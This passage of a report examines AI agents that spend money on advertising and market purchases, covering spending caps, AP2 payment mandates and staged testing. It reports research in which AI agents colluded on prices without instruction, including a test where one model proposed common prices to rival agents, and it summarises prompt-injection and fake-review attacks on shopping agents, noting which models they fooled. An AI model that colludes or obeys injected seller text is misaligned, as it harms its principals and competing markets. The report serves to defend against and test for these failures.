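The daily budget worked as Meta had designed it, which allowed the platform to spend up to 25% more than the stated amount. PhoneArena's *Meta's ad platform experiences huge glitch wiping out some customers' advertising budgets* reports that a Meta spokesman told reporters there was no evidence that accounts had exceeded this. The limit was far too high to help. The advertiser would have investigated any day's spending above $5,000. If it had set its budget at that amount, it could have lost at most $6,250, or $8,750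 with the 75% overspend that Meta now allows.

The advertiser could also have run its own check. Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023) quotes Meta's status notice, which gives 1 a.m. Pacific time as the start of the fault. If an advertiser in the continental US had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m., it would have averaged $7,500 to $12,000 an hour, depending on its time zone. If separate software had read the account's spending every ten minutes and paused the account when spending exceeded $500 an hour, the loss would have been about $2,500 at most, provided that Meta's figures were up to date and the pause command worked. Silicon Republic reports that Meta took nearly 16 hours to fix the fault after detecting it.

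Refunds were slow and uncertain. Meta began paying them on May 12, but unevenly, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug* reports that advertisers told the trade press Meta was unlikely to refund impressions it had delivered within their limits. An advertiser should therefore cap spending at an amount it can afford to lose.

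### Signed payment mandates

AP2, a protocol Google published in 2025 for shopping agents, lets companies outside the agent's control check the agent's spending limits. The second version, from April 2026, allows an agent to buy something while its user is away.

Suppose someone wants an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $200 from either of two shops. The agent drafts these conditions, and a separate screen with no language model behind it displays them for approval. Approval produces an "open mandate", a signed digital document stating the conditions and identifying the agent. When the agent finds a pair, the shop signs the exact order. The agent then signs a "closed mandate" tied to that order by a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the order. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures, the hash and the conditions before the payment goes through. AP2's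 *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires them to run these checks in ordinary code, even if they also use language models.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* resemble the limits above. They include a range of amounts for each payment, permitted sellers, dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. A signature can't enforce the total budget, because the signed document doesn't record what the agent has already spent. Someone has to keep a running total and check that each payment stays within the budget.

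AP2 is weaker on simultaneous purchases. A compromised agent might use one open mandate to approve several orders at once, much like the fifty open bids. The protocol requires the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model, to avoid this, though the wording may be a mistake. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. AP2's designers assume that any model could be an attacker, and such a model could ignore the requirement.

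The specification is also unclear about units, which could lead the agent to overspend. It defines the payment range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and it states no unit for the total budget. If the user sets a budget of 20,000 in cents and the payment company reads it as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000 instead of $200.

A valid mandate is good evidence that the user, or a provider acting for them, accepted certain conditions and that the purchase met them, but not that the purchase was what the user wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. An attacker who influences what the agent reads before signing doesn't need to forge anything, because the agent will sign the wrong order itself. The team demonstrated all eight high-risk threats, and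 countermeasures, on a system it built for the purpose because no complete public deployment was available.

AP2 is still developing. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. According to the alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as one starting point for a payment standard. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, was still working in October 2026 on a way for merchants and banks to see what a customer had authorized.

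The protocol doesn't suit individual ad auctions, which finish in a fraction of a second and have no order for a seller to sign. It could apply when an agent adds money to an advertising account. For example, a retailer might sign a mandate that lets its agent add up to $12,000 a day to one account, and the payment company would refuse anything above that limit.

### Waste within the caps

None of these limits ensures that the money is well spent. An agent that respects a $12,000 daily ceiling can waste $360,000 in a 30-day month without breaking a rule. AP2's designers similarly acknowledge that, when an agent is manipulated, the conditions in a mandate limit the worst loss but do not prevent a poor purchase.

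Tighter caps reduce the waste but also block good spending, as with the pillowcases. An operator can partly avoid this by limiting how much the agent may spend without a sale. The retailer's campaign averages one sale for every $50, so $500 should bring ten. If sales arrive independently at that rate, the chance of getting none from $500 is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Software that pauses the campaign after $500 without a sale would raise a false alarm about once every seven or eight months. Because the limit is in dollars rather than hours, the software waits longer on quiet nights, when the campaign spends less.

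Such a rule would probably have paused the Meta account early in the morning, while its daily budget still had tens of thousands of dollars left. The rule works less well when customers take days to buy, since sales from last week's clicks keep arriving after today's clicks have become worthless. The software should also count sales from the shop's own order records, because an ad seller who is paid for conversions has a reason to invent them.

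## Manipulation by sellers and collusion between agents

Publishers earn more when an agent accepts a high price, and platforms earn more when bids rise. Both also write much of what the agent reads before it decides, including offers, forecasts and performance reports. Rival bidders influence the agent mainly through prices. In experiments, language models that set prices or bids have sometimes stopped competing without being told to.

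### Offers written to persuade a model

An autobidder reads the numbers in a bid request, but an agent that buys blocks of impressions from publishers also reads text written by the seller. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly from Microsoft, tested how much this matters in *Magentic Marketplace*. They simulated a market in which one language model shopped for each customer and another answered for each business. The customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A purchase was worth twice the order's average price if it met all the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise.

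The researchers then edited some of the businesses' descriptions to include fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections that posed as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the strongest injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often won every payment for the businesses that used them. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the small models.

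Newer models probably resist manipulation better, but models differed widely. An operator who picks a cheap model to read thousands of offers may get the one that sellers can manipulate most easily.

Models that resisted manipulation could still be bad at comparing offers. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most biased. These rates don't measure the harm to customers, who lose nothing when an agent takes the first of several equal offers. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer.

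Suppose the shoe retailer's agent wants two million impressions, and three publishers offer equivalent blocks at $4, $5 and $6 per thousand. The cheapest block costs $8,000. If the offers arrive in random order and the agent takes the first, it pays $10,000 on average. If the most expensive publisher learns to answer fastest, the agent pays $12,000. Software can prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline and sorting them by price.

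Later studies confirm that sellers' text can lead agents to spend more. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text in search results and product pages steered shopping agents towards products two to three times as expensive. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses a seller's influence as the change in price that would have the same effect, though the estimate depends on the wording of the prompt. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market with 100 agents and restarts it from the same saved day with different instructions for 20 of them. Some of the 20 must meet quotas of sales and purchases within days. An advertising agent that must spend its budget by Friday faces similar pressure to accept a bad offer.

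### Stopping commands and checking claims

An operator can keep a seller's commands away from the model that spends the money. One model, with no access to tools, reads the offer and fills in a form that accepts only numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list. A second model, which spends the money, sees only the form. An instruction to ignore the price limit would not reach it, because the form has no field for such an instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies this idea to a shopping agent that reads product reviews, one of which contains an injected instruction.

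The form doesn't stop false claims. Suppose a publisher charges $5 per thousand impressions and reports that 90% of them appear on screen, when only half do. The retailer expects to pay $5.56 per thousand visible impressions but pays $10. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) studies attacks that contain no commands and work through the formatting, order and description of market data, and cautions that defences against prompt injection need to be tested separately against such attacks.

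To catch a bad price, software needs a comparison that the seller doesn't control. The retailer's own purchase records are a good start. If the retailer paid a median of $4 for similar impressions last month, the software could reject anything above $5.

A price limit based on recent purchases can drift upward if those purchases include the agent's own. An agent that always pays 25% above last month's median would raise the price from $4 to $7.81 in three months. The median should therefore include quotes the agent turned down, and a person should approve any increase in the limit. Narrow permissions reduce the damage if the agent still accepts a bad offer.

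### When the platform gives the advice

An advertising platform may supply the agent that recommends a bigger budget, forecast what that budget would achieve, and run the auctions where the money is spent. Even if the forecast is accurate, the recommendation can be bad for the advertiser. Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 on advertising and makes 250 sales, each yielding $50 in profit before advertising costs. The platform's agent correctly predicts that spending $12,000 would bring 280 sales. The average advertising cost per sale would rise from $40 to $43, which still looks profitable because it is below $50. But the extra 30 sales would cost about $67 each, so the platform would take in $2,000 more while the retailer's profit fell from $2,500 to $2,000.

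Platforms have a reason to give good advice, since advertisers who lose money may leave. But an advertiser is unlikely to notice a loss like this one, because its sales go up.

A platform and its sellers can also exploit an agent without cooperating. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform that learned which rankings worked best on AI shoppers while sellers learned which descriptions worked best. The combined harm to consumers was more than twice what two independent effects would have caused, because the ranking put manipulative descriptions where they worked best. The size of this effect must depend on the model. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly between identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results.

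Advertisers can check some of what a platform reports, but not all of it:

| Platform's figure | Independent check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount charged | Invoices and bank records | Whether people saw the ads |
| Clicks | Visits in the website's own logs | Whether the visitors were real customers |
| Sales due to advertising | Shop orders in regions with and without ads | Small effects, which chance can hide |
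| Forecast for a larger budget | Saved forecast compared with later orders | Changes in the market since the forecast |
| Price in a first-price auction | The advertiser's own bid | Whether a lower bid would have won |
| Price in a second-price auction | None without rivals' bids | Whether the runner-up's bid was genuine |

The regional comparison is the most useful of these checks. Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 on ads in a random half of its regions, and the platform credits them with 250 sales. The retailer's own records show 1,150 orders in those regions and 1,000 in the other half. The ads therefore produced about 150 extra sales, at $67 each rather than the $40 implied by the platform's count. Given chance variation alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 240, and differences between regions widen that range, so the retailer should repeat the comparison before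 it accuses anyone of inflating the figures.

### Agents that stop competing

Sellers engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices high without agreeing to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would do this. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for later and set a price. Its instructions were to seek long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

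On the experiment's scale, each product cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of $1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. The agents settled on prices above $1.47 under both versions of the instructions, and sometimes above $1.92. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it raised its next price by about four cents on average, so attempts to avoid price wars seem to explain part of the result. GPT-5.2 charged an average of $1.79 when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026.

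The team also tested first-price auctions, where colluding bidders keep their bids low. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. In theory, both should bid close to the full value, because otherwise either could win by bidding slightly more. The agents did so when told in their instructions that higher bids win more often. When told instead that lower winning bids bring higher profits, they often bid far less.

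Each bidder's average profit was 0.6% of the item's value under the first instruction and 11.5% under the second. One of the two bidders wins every auction, so the average winning bid must have been about 99% of the value under the first instruction and 77% under the second. For impressions worth $5 per thousand, the second instruction would cut the price from $4.94 to $3.85. The advertisers would gain, and the publisher would lose 22% of its revenue.

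This is weak evidence that agents would collude in advertising auctions. It comes from 24 runs with GPT-4 in March 2024, and bids fell with only one of the two instructions. Each agent apparently knew only its own valuation, so some bids may have been low because the agent didn't know its rival's valuation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents also settled on low bids, but their prompts told them to aim for this, so the result shows only that they can coordinate when prompted to.

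Prices can stay high without a threat of retaliation. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, using cheap models with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always started at $3.00 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at $2.50, both above the monopoly price of $2.05. They cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After that, they lowered their own price in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. Their prices stayed high largely because of where they started and where they stopped cutting.

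An agent like this may serve its principal badly. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would earn about 70% more until they responded. GPT-5 nano did even worse when it ran all four firms. The average price reached $2.62, and so many customers left that the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

### What weakens or strengthens the effect

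In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one condition at a time, mostly with an open model of 32 billion parameters. They compared prices with the level expected under competition.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical agents seeking long-run profit | 22% |
| One seeking long-run profit, one immediate profit | 10% |
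| Two agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One large and one small language model | 21% |
| Three identical agents | 36% |
| Four identical agents | 11% |
| Five identical agents | 3% |

The last row is reassuring for display advertising, where many bidders may compete for an impression, but less so for specialized search terms, which may attract only two or three. The number of rivals at which collusion breaks down also depends on the model. Four Claude agents in Lee's study kept prices more than 40% above the competitive level, compared with 11% for four agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

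Mixing models doesn't reliably reduce collusion, and an advertiser can't choose its rivals' models anyway. In Lee's experiment, two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, more than agents in markets using only one of those models. A market with one agent from each of the four providers captured only 2%. Lee calls this significantly less than the average for single-model markets, but the difference is not significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. Lee also summarizes *Institutional AI* (2026), in which pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

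A firm can choose how it uses its own agents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round using a full history that included rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices, from which software picked the actual prices. An advertising system in which the model sets a strategy and an autobidder places the bids is closer to the second design, so it may carry less risk. This is an inference from pricing experiments, and nobody has shown it for live advertising.

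Instructions are a less dependable way to reduce collusion. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a ban written into the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, report that GPT-5 mini did respond to such a prompt. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion, but prices hardly changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

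The auction's payment rule also affects the risk of collusion. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an agent may learn to bid low. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, which removes that incentive but makes a deliberate deal easier to keep. Suppose two advertisers each value an impression at $5 and agree that one will bid $5 and the other nothing. If the second broke the deal, it could win only by bidding more than $5, and would then pay $5 and make no profit.

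An auction platform could also reveal less about rivals' bids. In Fish and colleagues' auctions, agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving bidders the same figure when it moved to first-price auctions. Hiding it might make coordination harder, but honest advertisers would be less able to judge whether they had overpaid.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market. The best field evidence concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

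### The legal risk of a good result

If the retailer's agent cuts the price of impressions from $4.94 to $3.85 without losing sales, its report will look excellent. But the retailer can't tell from the average price whether the agent found better impressions or stopped competing with a rival's agent.

Tacit collusion is generally lawful in the United States unless someone proves an agreement, so low bids alone probably wouldn't make the retailer liable. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, a reason that may not apply to AI agents. The paper therefore proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. It also considers the objection that experiments may exaggerate the danger in markets with many firms or rapid change.

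The risk of collusion is greater when agents can exchange messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. If a company's agent did this in a real market, prosecutors would have a written proposal to fix prices, even if nobody at the company had intended to fix them.

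Competing advertisers can also become linked by hiring the same agency. Suppose an agency uses one agent to bid on the same search term for two shoe retailers. The agent can see both clients' budgets and maximum bids, so it could save both of them money by having them take turns bidding. A regulator might see this as bid rigging through an intermediary, which is a crime in the United States. The agency should give each client a separate agent with no access to the other's data or notes, and retailers should ask for this in writing.

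Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Glad later urged companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The department's long-running case against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, concerns information sharing between competitors.

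A retailer can start by finding out where its savings came from. If they came from avoiding poor impressions, its bids for good ones should be about the same as before. If its bids fell mainly in auctions against one or two familiar rivals, it should examine the agent's data, instructions and messages. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* concludes that reading an agent's reasoning cannot by itself detect collusion. If the retailer finds signs of an agreement, it should call a lawyer before finishing its own investigation. Glad advises applying for leniency immediately.

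## Testing the agent before and during live spending

Hard limits cap what a bad agent can lose, but an operator also needs to know whether the agent spends well. The operator can test this in six stages, risking more money only after the agent passes the previous one.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled bidding tasks | Whether the agent understands an auction's rules and stays within its means | How it runs a real campaign |
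| Replay of past auctions | What its bids would have won at past prices | How rivals would have responded |
| Simulator with responsive rivals | What happens when other bidders adjust | Behaviour that nobody built into the rivals |
| Shadow running, which logs the agent's proposals without executing them | How it handles live data, including faults and delays | The effects of its own decisions |
| Small live budget | Real bills, customers and sales | Rare faults and the effects of spending more |
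| Wider authority with written stop conditions | Results at full scale | Whether the next market will resemble this one |

### Controlled bidding tasks

In the simplest controlled tasks, the tester knows the right answer. If an item is worth $30 to the agent in a second-price auction, the agent should bid $30, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

Harder tasks have no single right bid, so the tester needs a baseline for comparison. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) adapted a card game in which four players collect sets of animals through auctions and secret offers. Over 242 games, seven inexpensive language models played against each other and against three simple programs that follow fixed rules and served as the baseline. A program that tracks every card and estimates its rivals' money ranked above six of the seven models, and one that pursues complete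 sets ranked above five. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly beat all three programs.

Some models bid more money than they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which finished last, did so in 1.2% of auctions, while the programs never did. At that rate, a tester who ran only 50 auctions would have about a 55% chance of seeing no such bid.

Models also raised their own unchallenged bids. In one auction, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else bid. Müller and Müller don't treat every such raise as a mistake, because an auction in the game ends only when every bidder passes in the same round, and the programs also raised their own bids often, in 59% to 67% of cases, compared with 75% for DeepSeek V3.2. But in a first-price advertising auction, raising an unchallenged bid only increases the price, so a test should include auctions without rivals.

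The models in these games were cheap, ran with reasoning set to low, and had to read the state of the game as text, while the programs received exact data. Stronger models would probably do better. But if an agent cannot beat a few lines of code at a task, the operator should use the code instead.

A test should also count failures to act. In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compete as retailers, bidding for scarce stock in first-price auctions, then setting resale prices and writing slogans. Each model started with 22,500 in simulated money. Average profits ranged from a loss of 58 to a gain of 36,589, and only a few models consistently increased their capital. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, lost nothing because it never made a valid bid in any of the ten runs. A tester who measured only losses would have rated it safe.

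### Simpler ways to ask for a bid

An operator can prevent some mistakes by changing how software presents the auction. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this on four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each model bid in second-price auctions against two rivals, for items worth up to $49. When the models had to name a bid, their average bids ranged from $0.50 to $5.30 below the item's value.

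In the simpler version, the price rose from zero in 50-cent steps, and at each step the model chose whether to stay in or leave. The winner and the price should be the same as before, but the model only has to compare the current price with the item's value. The average shortfall dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20. This version needs up to 60 model calls for a $30 item, which is far too slow while a page is loading but practical for buying a block of next week's impressions.

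A short text explaining what happens if the bid wins or loses also cut the average error, from $3.20 to $1.29, although this result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the 20 prompts tested. Asking the models to think about what rivals would bid increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. The best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on rivals' bids, so this advice only distracted the models.

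Newer models need less of this help. Given the standard wording, four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, missed the right bid by an average of only three cents.

### Replaying past auctions

Replay runs the agent through recorded auctions. Suppose the highest rival bid for a logged impression was $4.20 per thousand. If the agent bids $4.60, the software counts a win and charges $4.60 under first-price rules. The operator can run a month of auctions this way, and repeat them with different settings, without spending anything on advertising.

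In the replay, the rival's bid stays at $4.20 whatever the agent does. In a real market, a rival that started losing these impressions might fall behind its spending plan and raise its bid to $5, so the agent would lose an auction that the replay counts as a win. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the usual test on AuctionNet data, which inserts one advertiser at a time among fixed historical bids. The log also doesn't show whether someone who never saw an advertisement would have bought shoes after seeing it, so the replay has to estimate those sales.

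A replay can also leak information from the future. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used 2026 stock data to test a rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade. But companies often publish news after the market closes, so the rule often traded at prices set before the news came out. When Wang released each headline at its true publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

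Late sales create the same problem in advertising. In the earlier example, only 44 of the 96 sales from a day's clicks had arrived after one day. If a replay uses the completed sales records, the agent will see all 96 and judge campaigns better than it could during live spending. The replay should show the agent only what the report contained at the time.

Software that checks whether future data has leaked to the agent also needs testing. Wang's check replaces all data after a chosen date with random data, then looks for changes in what the agent saw before that date. Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak. In the 2026 runs, it missed three of the four kinds because the chosen dates fell on days when the agent made no decisions. After Wang moved the dates to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks across the three test periods.

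The model's training data may also include the outcomes it is being tested on. Given no market data, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall fairly accurately which stocks rose and fell in 2022, though this didn't seem to improve its trading. An operator can largely avoid the problem by replaying auctions held after the model's training data ends.

### When a good market looks like skill

Even a replay without leaks can make an agent look better than it is, as two trading benchmarks show. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave language models $100,000 each to trade 20 large American stocks in a simulation based on prices from March to June 2025. The baseline, which bought equal amounts of all 20 stocks and held them, returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison earned more, up to 2.5%, and the worst decline was smaller for all 13 than for the baseline.

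The paper draws conflicting conclusions from this. Its results section reports that most models beat the baseline, but its conclusion says they "rarely outperform simple baselines". The data support neither claim firmly. Kimi-K2, which ranked first overall, beat the baseline by 1.5 percentage points, but its returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs. It lost 4.6% when choosing from five stocks and gained 3.2% when choosing from ten. The simulation also left out trading costs.

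The choice of months affected the results even more. When Chen and colleagues tested the models, all of them did worse than the baseline in a falling market from January to April and better than it in a rising market from May to August. A portfolio of riskier stocks chosen without any skill would show the same pattern.

Wang's benchmark, from November 2026, separates skill from market exposure. In simplified form, with returns measured relative to holding cash:

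*agent's return* = *alpha* + *beta* × *market return* + *other exposures*

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. An agent with a beta of 0.5 gains about 6% when the market rises 12%, even if it picks stocks at random. Returns can also come from other exposures, such as a preference for fast-growing companies or stocks that have recently risen. Alpha is the return left after accounting for beta and these other exposures, and is the part that might reflect skill.

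Wang ran six small and mid-size models through a rising market, a falling one, and a crash followed by a recovery. In the median run, market and style exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but that alone is weak evidence, because single runs are so noisy that an agent with a true alpha of 10% a year would usually fail the test. The average alpha across all runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is more convincing. The agents' choices also did about as well as stocks picked at random from the same sector on the same day.

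This is much better evidence than the 2025 result because it covers three kinds of market, includes trading costs and measures exposure directly. It doesn't rule out skill in the strongest models, which neither benchmark tested. Two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one good run proves little.

In advertising, seasonal demand can make an agent look better than it is, just as a rising market can. Suppose the retailer hands its campaigns to an agent in November and sales rise by 30%. If sales also rose by 28% in similar regions where the old system still ran the campaigns, the agent improved them by less than 2%. Without those regions for comparison, the retailer would credit the agent with the seasonal increase too.

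### Rivals that respond

A simulator can test the agent against rivals that react, rather than against fixed historical bids. Dou and colleagues built one that generates about 500,000 impressions per bidding period and runs the agent against several kinds of conventional autobidder.

Yang and colleagues also test the new bidding method in three settings. In the first, all 48 simulated advertisers adopt it, which tests whether its advantage survives when everyone uses it. In the second, only half do, which tests whether they gain at the others' expense. In the third, seven advertisers double their budgets, as they might for Black Friday. A retailer planning a sale could use the third setting to see how its agent performs when rivals' budgets suddenly rise.

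The simulator sets a minimum price so that bidders can't collude on very low bids. An operator who wants to detect collusion should therefore also run it without the minimum. Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark for advertising platforms, so it counts the platform's revenue as a success. An advertiser should score the same runs by its own profit. In a live test on Kuaishou, one measure, called target cost, improved by 0.68%. This is weak evidence that gains in the simulator carry over to a real market.

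If rivals may also use language models, the test should include several such agents, because a group can perform badly in ways that a single agent does not. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people in a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models. The experiment is a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a buyer's offer meets a seller's.

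Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. In theory, six pairs should trade at about $2, for a total gain of $7.50. Smith's participants approached this price within five rounds, although nobody told them what it was. The table shows how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage, and how much of the possible gain the traders achieved.

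| Traders | Price gap, round 1 | Price gap, round 5 | Share of gain, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, although it was the smallest of the three models. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and waiting for the other side to concede. They completed only two to four trades per round on average, and many rounds ended with profitable trades still available.

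The comparison is limited because the results for each model average ten runs, while the human figures appear to come from a single session. Each round also stopped after 300 turns, and more time might have allowed more trades. But an agent negotiating for next Friday's impressions also has a deadline, and may end up with nothing if it haggles over cents. The test should therefore include a deadline and count missed purchases as losses.

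Struski and colleagues also point out that if language models fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding, a price above that level is weaker evidence of collusion than it would be among people.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and proposes changes, but the existing system still controls the spending. The operator can see whether the agent handles a late report or a missing stock file, and how often the gateway would have refused its requests.

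Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran trading agents in a similar way in *When Agents Trade*, using live market data and simulated portfolios. Their news feed was carefully checked but still contained articles that were a day or two out of date, a fault that a cleaned-up historical dataset could hide.

Qian and colleagues report two months of results for agents trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, which is too little data to judge the agents. One agent, running on GPT-4.1, gained 41% on Tesla shares, less than the 47% gain from simply holding them. It gained 3.8% on a second stock while the price fell 6.9%, but lost 3.3% on Bitcoin while Bitcoin rose slightly. Qian and colleagues present the Tesla result as a success because the agent's returns were smoother. An operator should decide before the test whether it wants smoother returns or higher ones.

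Shadow running has a further weakness in advertising. If the agent proposes cutting a bid from $4 to $3, the existing system still bids $4, and the next hour's report shows the results of the $4 bid. The operator can judge each proposal separately but can't see what results a series of them would have produced.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent makes one proposal an hour for 30 days, 720 in all, without a serious error. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is 3 divided by the number of proposals, or about 0.4%. At that rate, the agent could make a serious error every ten days on average.

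### A small live budget

The retailer can learn whether the agent's purchases bring in customers only by letting it spend real money. It can test this by putting the agent in charge of bidding in half of its regions and leaving the existing system in charge of the rest. The two systems must not bid in the same auctions, or they will push up each other's prices.

The test takes longer than most people expect. If each half expects *n* sales, chance alone gives the difference between them a standard deviation of about √(2*n*). A change of 10% shifts the difference by 0.1*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level, it has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for *n* gives

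*n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

The table shows the result for other changes, assuming 40 sales a day in each half.

| Change in sales | Sales needed in each half | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,280 | 157 days |
| 10% | 1,570 | 39 days |
| 20% | 390 | 10 days |
| 50% | 63 | 2 days |

A week's trial can therefore reveal a disastrous loss but not a modest one. Real tests need to run longer than calculated here, because regions differ, demand varies more than the calculation assumes, and the last sales arrive after the test ends.

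Giving the agent a smaller share reduces the possible loss but slows the test further. If the agent handles 8 of the 80 daily sales, the test needs about 870 sales from it, which takes 109 days. If the agent is 10% worse than the old system and each lost sale costs $50 in profit, the retailer would lose about $7,800 by the end of the test with an equal split and about $4,400 with the smaller share.

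It should also fix the test's length in advance. If it checks the figures every day and declares a winner at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive over 39 days rises from 5% to roughly 30%.

A test with a small budget can't show how the agent will perform with a large one. In the earlier pacing example, four times the spending bought only twice the value. The operator should therefore raise the budget in steps, as Wu and colleagues did in their live test, but keep some regions on the old system throughout.

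### Stop conditions

Before each increase, the operator should write down what will end or pause the trial. Once the agent is running, it is tempting to explain away a bad week. The retailer's conditions might be:

- $5,000 of spending brings 76 sales or fewer, when it should bring about 100.
- The gateway refuses more than three of the agent's requests in a day.
- The platform's bill differs from the retailer's own spending record by more than 2%.
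- Someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools without a retest.

The first condition has a less than 1% chance of being met by luck if the agent is meeting its target of $50 per sale, and it would almost certainly detect a halving of sales. A campaign that spends $4,800 a day would have a false alarm every four or five months. The count should include only clicks old enough for most of their sales to have arrived. This delays the pause, so the hourly cap still has to limit losses until then.

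Pausing the agent requires less evidence than expanding its authority, because a mistaken pause loses the retailer some of the agent's benefit for a few days, while a mistaken expansion puts more money at risk. The document should also name the system that takes over during a pause and the person who may restart the agent.

### Retesting after a change

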